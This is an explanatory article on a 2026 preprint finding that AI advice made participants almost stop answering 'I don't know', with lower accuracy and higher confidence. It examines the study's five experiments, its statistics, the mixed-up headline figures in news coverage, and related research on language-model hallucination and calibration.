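# AI advice, accuracy and confidence: the July 2026 study of "I don't know" answers

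## What the study claims and where its headline numbers come from

In July 2026, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, three researchers in France and Italy, reported a series of online experiments on how people handle hard questions when an AI system is available to answer them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, they found that people almost stopped admitting they didn't know once an AI answer was available, even though the AI was usually wrong.

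The paper is by Chiara Marcoccia (École Normale Supérieure), Walter Quattrociocchi (Sapienza University of Rome) and Valerio Capraro (University of Milano-Bicocca). They posted it on 15 July 2026 as a preprint, a paper put online before journal publication. It covers five experiments, numbered 1a, 1b, 2, 3 and 4, with 3,132 participants in total. All participants were given the same six questions about visual details in films. The baseline group had no AI, while the AI group could ask for an AI answer or, in Study 4, saw one automatically.

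The study's main question is whether having an AI answer available changes whether a person answers at all, rather than whether they answer correctly. Its main outcome is therefore the withheld answer, which the authors call "judgment suspension". Two of the authors classified the responses. They counted "I don't know", "I'm not sure", an empty box and random typing as withheld answers, but counted a hesitant "green?" as an attempt.

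The authors chose the questions so that the AI would get them wrong. The model was Step 3.5 Flash, from the company StepFun, and participants never saw its name. With a reliable assistant, a fall in "I don't know" answers would be no cause for concern, because people would be using a good source. That explanation doesn't apply to a model that is nearly always wrong. Because the questions were selected to produce errors, the results can't be used to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. On 9 July 2026 the authors put the same six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did well on some of them. All three correctly identified the pet of Asenath, a character in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, as a cat, while the three stored answers from Step 3.5 Flash were a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

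The study shows that participants trusted the advice more than it deserved, but not that they were foolish to do so. They could not easily tell that the model gets these six questions wrong, and anyone used to good answers from chatbots had some reason to expect another.

Researchers call an error like the capuchin monkey a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the word for confident, plausible falsehoods from a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One real meaning is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude named an investment fund. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3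 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

A model that makes up an answer is like a student who bluffs in a written exam instead of leaving a blank. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to facts that appear only once in a model's training text. A model can learn spelling because its patterns recur millions of times, but there is no pattern from which to work out a birthday. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should make up wrong answers for at least a fifth of birthdays. The color of a cartoon turtle is a similar kind of fact, since knowing the film's plot does not help anyone work it out.

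### The headline figures

News coverage of the study focused on three pairs of numbers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, published on 19 July 2026, lists all three together: "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Each pair comes from a different set of participants, though a reader would naturally assume that all three describe the same people. Only the last column of this table follows one set throughout.

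| Outcome | Headline figure, baseline group to AI group | Who the participants were | The same outcome in Study 2's unpaid groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld answers | 44% to 3% | Study 1b alone, 310 people | 17% to 1% |
| Accuracy | 27% to 9% | Unpaid groups of Studies 2, 3 and 4 together, 1,224 people | 28% to 10% |
| Confidence, from 0 to 100 | 30 to 76 | Unpaid groups of Study 2, 388 people with usable ratings | 30 to 76 |

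Participants in the "unpaid" groups received a small flat fee for taking part, as everyone did, but no money depended on their answers. In Studies 2, 3 and 4, the authors also offered about half the participants payment for accuracy. These participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money when they withheld an answer.

The mixture arose because the authors reported different outcomes for different experiments. For Studies 1a and 1b, they reported only withheld answers. They added accuracy from Study 2 onward and collected confidence ratings only in Study 2, so there is no accuracy or confidence figure to go with the 44%. In Study 2, the only experiment with all three outcomes, withheld answers also nearly disappeared, but from a much lower starting rate, falling from 17% to 1%.

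Combining the pairs of percentages is misleading because no baseline group in the study both withheld 44% of answers and got 27% right. Together, those figures would mean that 29% of answers were wrong, which suggests a cautious group that mostly answered when it had a good idea of the answer. In Study 2, the unpaid baseline group withheld 17% of answers, got 28% right and got about 55% wrong. In Studies 3 and 4, the baseline groups got about 40% wrong. People without AI often guessed wrong, but they also declined to answer some questions, which the AI group hardly ever did.

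The percentages are averages over answers, not shares of people. The 44% figure for "willingness to say 'I don't know'" means that the average participant withheld an answer on between two and three of the six questions. At 3%, there was about one withheld answer for every six people. Accuracy is the share of all six questions that a participant answered correctly, so a withheld answer counts as not correct. The fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% is a drop from between one and two correct answers per person to about half of one.

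This way of counting gives no credit for caution. A pupil who answers only three questions out of ten, all correctly, scores 30%, the same as a pupil who answers all ten and gets seven wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that, in tests of AI models, such a measure favors guessing over leaving a blank, because a guess might be right. The AI group in Marcoccia and colleagues' study attempted nearly every question and still scored lower, so the measure cannot explain their lower score.

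The headline's "twice as confident" only roughly matches the numbers beside it. Confidence rose from 30 to 76, or about two and a half times, as the authors say in their discussion. In the abstract they write that confidence "nearly doubled", which matches the paid groups in Study 2, where average confidence rose from 37.7 to 73.5. The headline's other ratio, accuracy cut to a third, holds for the unpaid groups.

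The Next Web also reported that, among people with AI, having money at stake raised the rate of "I don't know" answers from 3% to 8% and accuracy from 9% to 16%. The accuracy figures are a fair comparison of the combined unpaid and paid groups. The "I don't know" figures again combine two experiments. The 3% is from Study 1b, in which nobody had money at stake, and the 8% matches the paid AI group of Study 3. Within Study 3, the rate rose from 1.7% to 7.8%, and within Study 2 it barely rose, from 1.4% to 1.8%.

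### Confidence and calibration

In this study, "confidence" means how sure participants said they were. After each question in Study 2, they rated their confidence in their answer on a scale from 0 to 100. A participant could choose 95 and still be wrong.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) give the standard test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which is that 80% of the answers someone gives with 80% confidence should be right. Someone who is 20% sure of each answer and gets 20% of them right is therefore perfectly calibrated, despite knowing very little. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues define overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of right answers, so a quiz team that feels 70% sure on average and gets half the questions right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

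The jump in confidence from 30 to 76 is worrying only when compared with the accuracy of the same people, and only Study 2 allows that comparison. If the advice had been correct three times in four, a confidence of 76 would have been about right.

Some overconfidence would be unsurprising here even without AI. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One explanation that Michael and colleagues discuss is that accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder. They found a similar pattern in language models. Across six sets of questions, eleven models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, and their overconfidence was greatest on the difficult sets. The six questions in this study are hard because they ask about film details that hardly anyone remembers. The baseline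 group is therefore essential, because it shows how confident people are when they answer from memory alone.

### What the authors predicted in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data. A result they predicted is better evidence than one they didn't. Without such a record, researchers can run many comparisons and report only the ones that came out well, sometimes without noticing.

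None of the study's three headline pairs of numbers comes from a preregistered prediction. Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered four of their five experiments. They did not preregister Study 1b, which produced the 44% and 3% figures, because it was almost identical to Study 1a. The accuracy and confidence comparisons were exploratory, meaning that the researchers did not commit to a prediction beforehand. The preregistered test of the central claim was Study 1a, with 314 people, in which withheld answers fell from 36% to 6%. The main prediction for the later experiments was instead that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers when AI was available, and the results did not support it.

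All this would be a serious weakness if the effect were small. Selective reporting can make a borderline result look significant, but it is hard to see how it could produce a fall that appeared in five separate samples and measured 16 percentage points even in the weakest of them. Preregistration does matter when choosing which number to repeat. The drop from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five, but the drop from 36% to 6% is the preregistered result.

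## How the five experiments worked

Marcoccia and colleagues built all five experiments around questions on which the AI would give bad advice, so that sensible reliance on a good source could not explain a fall in "I don't know" answers. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether people would behave the same way with an AI that is usually right.

### The six questions

During Study 1a, the authors saved three replies from Step 3.5 Flash to each of the six film questions. They used those replies as the AI advice in the other four studies.

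| Question | Correct answer | The three recorded AI replies |
|---|---|---|
| Animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* | A sea monster or griffin | Boar; crocodile; wolf |
| Agatha's signature hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* | A crown braid (or milkmaid braid) | Finger waves; two braids coiled above the ears; loose waves |
| Color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* | White and red | Blue; yellow with black trim; white with dark blue trim |
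| Vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* | A blue 2008 Toyota Aygo | A 2007 Fiat 500; an Alfa Romeo Giulia; a 1960 Fiat 600 |
| Color of the turtle in Enzo d'Alò's *Momo* | Green, with a brown shell that sometimes glows blue | Grey; yellow with black patterns; green |
| Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams* | A cat | Monkey; falcon; dove |

Not all 18 recorded replies were incorrect, although the authors describe them that way. Their scoring key accepts "green" for the turtle and "white" for the uniform, so a participant who copied either color would have been right.

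Many of the replies include made-up supporting details. One gives the turtle a nickname, "the Grey Turtle", and traces it to the novel behind the film. Another has Monica Bellucci playing Monica, a part that belongs to Paola Cortellesi. A third gives Agatha a birthmark shaped like a pentagram, when in the film it is shaped like Mexico. Someone who knew the film well could catch these errors, but to anyone else they probably looked like signs of knowledge. The replies also contradict one another, a strong hint that the model was guessing, but a participant who asked for advice saw only one of the three and couldn't compare them.

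### Why a language model gets film details wrong

The authors looked for details so minor that hardly anyone would have written about them online. A model that learns from text can recall only what somebody wrote down, and people tend not to write down what is obvious, which researchers call "reporting bias". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that large collections of text mention an everyday object's color less often when the object has one typical color than when its color varies. A writer is more likely to mention a banana's color when it is green than when it is yellow. Similarly, someone reviewing *Momo* has little reason to mention that the turtle is green.

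Pictures can fill some of this gap. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from images and their captions. Captions leave out a lot too. The researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, really describe where one thing is in relation to another. Making the models larger did not make up for such omissions. But the researchers set colors aside as an easier case, because a color is visible in the image and captions mention colors fairly often. "Black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. A model that had seen stills from *Momo* might therefore know the turtle's color even if nobody had described it. But Step 3.5 Flash was trained only on text and takes only text as input, according to NVIDIA's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a summary sheet for developers.

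According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is well established that the less often something appears in a model's training data, the more likely the model is to make up information about it. Kalai and colleagues point out that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts repeat it. Their calculation about birthdays that appear only once builds on the mathematician Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many facts in a sample turn up exactly once, there are probably many more that didn't turn up at all. For example, a birdwatcher who sees twenty species in a morning, most of them only once, can expect to find new ones in the afternoon.

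When the fact is missing, a model can still guess from general knowledge. In the recorded reply that calls the turtle green, the model adds that this is "consistent with the natural coloration of many turtle species". The guess was reasonable, and it happened to be correct.

Missing text does not explain all six failures. Fan costume guides describe Agatha's braids at length, and at least one trivia site mentions Asenath's cat. Step 3.5 Flash got these wrong as well, so some of the errors come from the particular model. StepFun's technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system "tailored for coding and work-centric tasks". It scored 97.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition for American high school students. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a version that had completed only the first stage of training scored 31.6%, which was normal for its type. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored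 27% at the same stage, although it has more than three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned).

### How leading models did on the same questions

The authors checked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the results show how much depended on the choice of model. All three got Monica's vehicle wrong. ChatGPT's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was public transport, and Claude's was a 2016 Toyota Auris, which is the right make but the wrong car. On the other five questions, ChatGPT and Gemini gave answers that the scoring key accepts.

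Claude did less well. It was right about the hairstyle, the uniform and the cat, but it described the turtle's shell as purple. It didn't name a single animal for the pirate ship's figurehead, and said instead that the artist, Albert Uderzo, drew different figureheads in different albums. This is a fair objection, since the question doesn't name a film or album.

Several of these replies cited websites or displayed pictures from the films, so the chatbots were evidently looking things up. The authors mention no web search for Step 3.5 Flash, which received the question and an instruction to answer briefly. The check therefore compares finished consumer products with a model working from memory. It also covers only one published reply per question from each chatbot, so it is a rough guide to their general accuracy. But it does show that the experiment would not have worked with ChatGPT-5.5,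 because most of the advice would have been right. Another reason the authors chose Step 3.5 Flash was that it was easy to connect to Qualtrics, their survey software.

### One question in each version

For the turtle question, for example, a participant in the baseline group saw the question and could type "green", type "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

In Studies 1a, 1b, 2 and 3, a participant in the AI group saw the same question with an option to ask an AI. In Study 1a, choosing this option sent the question to Step 3.5 Flash, and the reply appeared on the screen. In the other three studies, the software picked one of the recorded replies at random, so one participant might read that the turtle was grey and another that it was yellow. Participants then entered their own answer and could copy the AI, ignore it or still reply "I don't know".

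Study 4 removed the choice by automatically showing one of the three recorded replies next to the question, much as a search engine shows an AI summary above its results. The participant still had to enter an answer or decline to give one.

With ten cents to gain or lose on each answer, the payment rule in Studies 2, 3 and 4 implies a definite answering threshold, the level of confidence above which it pays to answer. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, giving it earns on average

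10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents.

Answering earns money on average only when *p* is above one half. Someone who is 30% sure that the turtle is yellow loses four cents on average by answering, while someone who is 75% sure gains five. A participant who cared only about the money would therefore answer when more than 50% sure and otherwise write "I don't know". In Study 2 the authors explained the rule once, before the first question. In Studies 3 and 4 a reminder also appeared on screen with every question.

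Over six questions a participant could gain or lose at most 60 cents, which is more than the basic fee of £0.30. The authors do not explain how they collected losses from someone who got nearly everything wrong. If participants assumed they could not end up owing money, they would have worried less about wrong answers than the rule suggests.

### Why the authors ran five studies

| Study | Participants | AI advice | Source of the advice | Payment for accuracy | Confidence rating |
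|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request | Live | None | No |
| 1b | 310 | On request | Recorded | None | No |
| 2 | 812 | On request | Recorded | About half of participants; rule explained once | Yes |
| 3 | 843 | On request | Recorded | About half of participants; reminder with every question | No |
| 4 | 853 | Automatic | Recorded | About half of participants; reminder with every question | No |

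Study 1a tested the basic claim, but about 10% of requests to the live AI failed, possibly because the system was overloaded. The authors thought these failures were too rare to matter. The failures probably weakened the measured effect, since participants who asked for advice and got none were in much the same position as the baseline group. To settle the point, the authors ran Study 1b with recorded replies, so that everyone who asked for advice received a complete answer.

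Neither of these studies gave participants a reason to avoid mistakes. Earlier psychological research had found that people withhold more answers when the penalties for errors increase. "I don't know" answers had nearly disappeared, but this might have been a habit that people would drop once mistakes were penalized. Study 2 tested this by putting money at stake, and it also introduced the confidence ratings.

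The unpaid baseline group in Study 2 withheld far fewer answers than the baseline groups in the first two studies. The authors suspected that asking people to rate their confidence had encouraged them to guess, because it is odd to rate your confidence in "I don't know". They also worried that participants had forgotten the payment rule after reading it only once. Study 3 therefore dropped the confidence ratings and added reminders of the rule.

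The researchers designed Study 4 to reflect how people increasingly encounter AI answers outside the laboratory, where search engines and writing software offer them unasked. Everyone in the AI group had an answer on the screen, so the study measured the effect of being shown one. Studies 1a to 3 had instead measured the effect of being able to ask an AI, which some participants chose not to do.

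### What participants knew about the AI

Marcoccia and colleagues do not report what they told participants about the AI's reliability. They refer readers to the instructions in the project's online materials.

This gap matters because what people believe about an adviser affects how far they follow it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), researchers asked people to tell truth from lies with the help of an AI. When participants weren't told that the AI was poor, they did worse than they could have done on their own. Their performance recovered once the researchers revealed how accurate the AI was. The researchers concluded that participants had relied too much on the poor AI partly because of what they expected AI to do.

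If participants in the film study were simply offered help from "an AI", they would have had to rely on similar expectations. The results would be more striking if participants had been warned that the AI might be wrong, and less striking if it had been recommended to them. The exact wording about declining to answer also matters, because people are more likely to say "I don't know" when they know it is an acceptable reply.

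### Recruitment, coding and preregistration

The authors recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. From Study 1b onward, they accepted only people based in the United States and excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier study. *Like a Cat on a Highway* is an Italian comedy and d'Alò is an Italian director, so many participants had probably seen neither film and could only guess at those two questions.

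The authors calculated that Study 1a needed 254 people for a 99% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, and they aimed for 300. Each of the last three studies needed 648 people because the authors were looking for a much smaller effect, and they aimed for 800. They removed 72 repeat entries across the five studies, keeping the first entry each time.

The researchers assigned participants to groups at random. Studies 1a and 1b had two groups, with and without AI. The later studies split each of these into paid and unpaid groups, making four. Random assignment should spread film buffs and cautious people about evenly across the groups within a study, so a large difference between the groups must come from the AI or the money. It doesn't even out differences between studies, which drew on different people at different times. The low rate of withheld answers in the Study 2 baseline group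 may therefore partly reflect who took part, as well as the confidence ratings.

Participants answered online, so they could have used a search engine. The authors did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked elsewhere. People in the baseline group could also have looked answers up, and both groups had more reason to do so when money was at stake.

The two authors who classified the answers by hand agreed on nearly every response and resolved the few differences by discussion. They had planned to check their work with two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped this check because both models were unreliable at the task. The authors do not mention hiding from the coders which group each answer came from, a common precaution against unconscious bias, though replies as plain as "I don't know" or "green" left little room for bias.

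In the preregistrations for Studies 2, 3 and 4 the authors committed themselves to an equation that estimates the effects of AI and payment together:

withheld answers = *a* + *b*₁ × AI + *b*₂ × payment + *b*₃ × (AI × payment)

"AI" is 1 for participants with AI advice and 0 for the rest, and "payment" is 1 for participants with payment and 0 for the rest. *a* is the rate of withheld answers with neither AI advice nor payment. *b*₁ is the change in that rate with AI advice alone, and *b*₂ is the change with payment alone. *b*₃ is how much AI advice changes the effect of payment. If payment raised the rate of withheld answers by ten percentage points without AI advice but by only four with it, *b*₃ would be minus six percentage points.

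The authors' main prediction was that *b*₃ would be negative. They also predicted that *b*₂ would be positive, meaning that people without AI would say "I don't know" more often when mistakes cost them money. They used the same form of equation for the exploratory analyses of accuracy and confidence.

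## How "I don't know" almost disappeared

In all eight comparisons, the AI group withheld far fewer answers than the baseline group. Each percentage below is the average share of the six questions on which participants withheld an answer.

| Study | Payment for accuracy | Baseline group | AI group | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 35.7% | 6.4% | 29.3 |
| 1b | No | 43.6% | 2.6% | 41.0 |
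| 2 | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 15.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 19.3 |
| 3 | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 30.0 |
| 3 | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 32.9 |
| 4 | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 33.3 |
| 4 | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 32.2 |

The unpaid AI groups withheld answers at similar rates even though their baselines were far apart. Four of the five withheld between 1% and 3% of answers. The fifth, in Study 1a, withheld 6.4%, probably because about a tenth of requests to the live AI failed. If participants whose requests failed withheld answers as often as the baseline group did, the failures would have added three to four percentage points, roughly the gap between Studies 1a and 1b.

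Chance is not a plausible explanation for falls this large. In Study 1a the difference of 29.3 points had a standard error of about 3.5 points, the typical amount the result would vary if the authors repeated the study with new participants. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a *t* statistic of 8.3, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *t* is above about 2. If AI advice made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a hundred trillion studies. The authors tested only for a fall, so their 95% confidence interval has a lower limit and no upper one. The lower limit was 23.5 points in Study 1a and 34.2 points in Study 1b, where *t* was 11.8.

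People in the baseline groups differed widely in how often they withheld an answer. In Studies 1a and 1b, individual withholding rates had a standard deviation of roughly 40 percentage points, compared with the 20 or so that chance would produce if everyone were equally likely to withhold each answer. Many people must therefore have withheld nearly every answer, while many others guessed nearly every time. For the average in the AI group to be as low as 3%, even the kind of person who would otherwise decline most of the questions must have been answering them.

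### Why the baseline ranged from 17% to 44%

The baseline groups all answered the same six questions, but their rates of "I don't know" answers differed. The gap between 36% in Study 1a and 44% in Study 1b could easily be chance, since each group had only about 155 people and a few more who often answered "I don't know" would move the average. The 17% in Study 2 is too low to be due to chance.

Study 3 gives some support to the researchers' suspicion that the confidence ratings encouraged guessing. When they dropped the ratings, the unpaid baseline rose from 17% to 32%. The new reminders of the payment rule can't explain this rise, because unpaid participants never saw them. The rise could be due to dropping the ratings or to a difference between the people who signed up. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some participants to rate their confidence and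 others not to, which they never did.

The ratings could have encouraged guessing by giving people another way to express doubt. A participant who would have typed "I don't know" could instead type "green" and rate it 5 out of 100. *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government* (Vidigal, 2024) tested a similar idea in a survey experiment with 2,161 people. Some got multiple-choice questions, each followed by a question about certainty, and others got questions with certainty built into the answers, such as "probably true" and "definitely true". Vidigal expected that people who could express uncertainty in their answer would need "don't know" less, at least among women, who chose it more often. Instead, women averaged 0.85 "don't know" answers with certainty built in and 0.65 without, and men averaged 0.56 and 0.45. This counts somewhat against the idea, but both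 formats asked about certainty at some point, and they also differed in using multiple-choice questions or true-or-false statements.

Psychologists have evidence that rating one's confidence can change one's performance, an effect they call reactivity. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews experiments in which people solved visual puzzles with or without confidence ratings. In one, the ratings improved performance overall. In another, they helped people who were confident in their reasoning and hurt people who were not. The film questions are closer to general-knowledge questions, for which the one comparison cited in the review found no effect. Most of this work concerns how well people perform, but the issue in Study 2 is whether they answer at all.

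More recent experiments count against the authors' explanation. In *Rating our certainty*, Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate when various pictures were painted. Those who also rated their confidence gave less extreme estimates. The researchers connect this with earlier work in which confidence ratings made people require more evidence before deciding. Such caution should produce more "I don't know" answers, but Study 2 had fewer. The authors' explanation is still reasonable, because rating an "I don't know" is more awkward than rating a date, but it is a guess about one low number.

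44% is a poor choice for a typical baseline. Four baseline groups (in Studies 1a, 1b, 3 and 4) answered the questions without payment or confidence ratings, and their rates average about 36%.

The 36% rate is specific to these questions, the way they were asked and the people who answered them. Paid online workers may be unusually ready to say "I don't know". Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, found that workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs chose "don't know" on political questions even when they knew something about the answer. People on two other survey platforms did not. Brown and Pope think these workers have learned to avoid errors because employers use trick questions to catch careless workers. Marcoccia and colleagues recruited from Prolific, where similar habits could develop because some researchers also screen out careless workers.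 Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, for example, accepted only Prolific workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

Wording can matter even more. In medical trials, researchers sometimes ask patients to guess whether they received the real treatment or a sham. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* compares two trials that, in its authors' view, hid this from patients equally well. "I don't know" made up 60% of answers in one trial and 99% in the other. The authors attribute such differences to how the question is phrased and how the questioner and patient interact.

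None of this undermines the comparison between groups within each experiment, but it makes a rate of 36% or 44% a poor guide to how often people admit ignorance in general.

### Advice that nobody requested

Withheld answers fell by about as much when advice appeared automatically as when participants had to ask for it. In Study 4, where it appeared automatically, the fall was 33 points among unpaid participants and 32 among paid ones, compared with 30 and 33 in Study 3, where participants had to ask. This suggests that the fall in Study 3 was not just due to people feeling committed to using advice they had asked for.

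This comparison is between two experiments with different participants, who were not randomly assigned to requested or automatic advice. It is still fair because the baseline groups in Studies 3 and 4 withheld at similar rates, and both studies used the same questions, recorded replies and payment rule.

The similarity is less surprising because unpaid participants in Study 2, who could choose whether to see the advice, requested it on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. Showing it to everyone could only slightly increase how often people saw it.

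Whether people ask for advice can matter for other outcomes, such as how closely they copy it. Colombatto and colleagues had participants plan events such as a camping trip, with advice written by GPT-4. When participants could choose whether to see the advice, 53% of the plans written by those who asked for it were near copies. When the researchers decided at random who saw it, the figure was 25%. Part of this gap is probably due to who asks, since the people who requested advice had less confidence in their own planning and more in the AI. The task also differed, since most people have some ideas of their own about a camping trip, while someone who has never seen *Momo* has little to put in place of "grey".

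The result matters for the search summaries and writing assistants that Study 4 imitates. The companies that design these products, not their users, decide to consult an AI, so advising users to think twice before asking one would come too late. Unlike Study 4's participants, who were all given an empty answer box, someone reading search results can scroll past the summary, open another page or give up on the question.

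### The prediction that failed

The main prediction for Studies 2, 3 and 4 was that payment would increase withholding by less when AI advice was available. Statisticians call such a difference between two effects an interaction.

In Study 3, payment raised the rate of withheld answers from 31.7% to 40.7% without AI, or by about nine points, and from 1.7% to 7.8% with AI, or by about six. The interaction is the second increase minus the first, or about minus three points. The authors predicted a negative interaction, but this one is so small, and people varied so much, that it could easily be due to chance.

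| Study | Effect of payment without AI | Effect of payment with AI | Interaction | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.8 points | +0.4 points | −3.4 points | .312 |
| 3 | +8.9 points | +6.2 points | −2.8 points | .506 |
| 4 | +4.8 points | +6.0 points | +1.2 points | .784 |

The *p* value is the probability of an interaction at least this large, in either direction, if the true interaction were zero. Researchers usually want it below .05, and all three values are well above that. In Study 4, the interaction also has the opposite sign from the one predicted.

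The paper reports two results from Study 2 inconsistently. Its summary gives *p* = .274 for the interaction, but its analysis gives .312, which fits the reported *t* of −1.01. For the effect of payment without AI, the paper reports *p* = .253 with a *t* of 1.43, which corresponds to a *p* of about .15. Neither correction changes a conclusion.

A non-significant result does not prove that there is no interaction, and interactions are especially hard to detect. The statistician Gelman (2023) explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. A main effect compares two averages, but an interaction compares four, each from a smaller group. In a balanced experiment, this doubles the standard error. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, which Gelman considers a reasonable starting assumption, researchers need sixteen times as many participants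 to detect it as reliably as the main effect.

The study recruited enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting an interaction between payment and AI advice that statisticians conventionally call "small". That convention depends on how much people vary, and these participants varied a great deal, so a "small" interaction in Study 3 works out at about 17 percentage points. Payment raised withholding by only nine points without AI, so even if AI advice had cancelled that effect, the interaction would have been minus nine points. A study of this size would detect that only slightly more than half the time. In Study 2, where payment added less than four points, the chance would have been about one in five.

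The three experiments are more informative when pooled. A rough average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates puts the interaction at minus two points, with a 95% range from about minus six to plus two. AI may therefore weaken the effect of payment, but it is unlikely to remove it entirely, because payment clearly increased withholding among people with AI in Studies 3 and 4.

The authors' secondary prediction, that payment would increase withholding without AI, was somewhat better supported. Without AI, payment increased withholding in all three studies, but the effect was significant only in Study 3. In Study 4, payment added five points without AI, which was not significant, and six points with AI, which was. The second estimate is more precise because almost everyone in the unpaid AI group withheld nothing, so there was little variation in that group to obscure a change.

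Whether AI reduces the effect of money also depends on how the effect is measured. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, illustrate this with an invented company that offers mentoring to stop employees from quitting. Mentoring cuts the quitting rate from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The drop is much larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but much larger for remote staff as a proportion of the original rate (76% against 30%). Both descriptions are correct, and which one is useful depends on what the company has to decide.

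Study 3 has the same structure. Payment raised the rate of withheld answers by more percentage points without AI, but it multiplied the rate by 4.6 with AI and by only 1.3 without it. In relative terms, payment had a stronger effect on people with AI, the reverse of what the authors predicted. The 4.6 should be read with some caution because it starts from about 20 withheld answers in a group of about 210 people. The low starting rate also makes the failed prediction more interesting, because the same incentive normally produces a smaller change in percentage points when a group starts near zero. Had payment raised the odds of withholding by the same factor in both groups, the AI group would have gone from 1.7% to about 2.5%, rather than the actual 7.8%, and the interaction would have been strongly negative.

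Payment also led people to request less advice, but that can't fully explain why they withheld more. Withholding rose by almost the same amount in Study 4, where everyone saw the advice.

The Next Web's summary was that "monetary incentives barely helped". That is fair in absolute terms for withheld answers, since paid participants with AI in Studies 3 and 4 still withheld less than a fifth as many answers as paid participants without it. Payment had a clearer effect on accuracy.

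### What counts as a withheld answer

The published rates combine participants who thought hard and wrote "I don't know" with those who left the box empty or typed random letters to reach the next page, though only the first group clearly suspended judgment.

Survey researchers have long worried that some people answer "don't know" to save effort. *Political and affective polarisation in a democracy in crisis*, which describes a Spanish panel survey, notes that an explicit "don't know" option attracts these people as well as those who don't know. The survey's designers left the option out and let respondents skip questions instead.

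Leaving the box empty took less work than copying the AI in every experiment, yet hardly anyone left it empty when AI was available. Copying meant requesting an answer, reading it and typing something in Studies 1a to 3, and reading and typing in Study 4. This makes it less likely that withheld answers in the film study fell partly because people who wanted to save effort copied the AI instead. Payment also slightly increased withholding in the baseline groups, which suggests that at least some people were weighing the risk of a wrong answer.

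Hedged guesses raise the opposite problem. "Green?" counts as an attempt, so the measure misses some of the doubt that people expressed. This probably makes the baseline groups look surer than they were, since people working from memory had good reason to add a question mark. The measure could also hide doubt in the AI groups, because a participant who copied "monkey" while suspecting it was wrong still counts as having answered. The fall from 36% to 6% therefore means that fewer people declined to answer, but some of those who answered may still have had doubts.

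## What happened to right and wrong answers

In all three experiments where Marcoccia and colleagues scored accuracy, participants with AI got fewer questions right than participants without it. Each percentage below is the average share of the six questions that a group answered correctly.

| Study | Payment for accuracy | Baseline group | AI group | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
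| 2 | No | 27.6% | 10.0% | 17.6 |
| 2 | Yes | 33.4% | 17.3% | 16.1 |
| 3 | No | 27.8% | 10.5% | 17.3 |
| 3 | Yes | 26.9% | 16.0% | 10.9 |
| 4 | No | 27.1% | 7.2% | 19.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 27.1% | 14.3% | 12.8 |

The authors had not preregistered these six comparisons, but that matters little because the smallest *t* statistic among them is 5.2, far too large to be due to chance.

The three unpaid baseline groups all scored between 27% and 28%, even though the share of answers they withheld ranged from 17% to 35%. The Study 2 group attempted many more questions than the Study 3 group without scoring higher. Accuracy alone does not show the extra wrong answers, and the same is true in tests of language models. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often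 declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

### Where the extra wrong answers came from

In Study 3, the four groups' answers divided as follows. The figure for wrong answers is the total minus the right and withheld answers.

| Group in Study 3 | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
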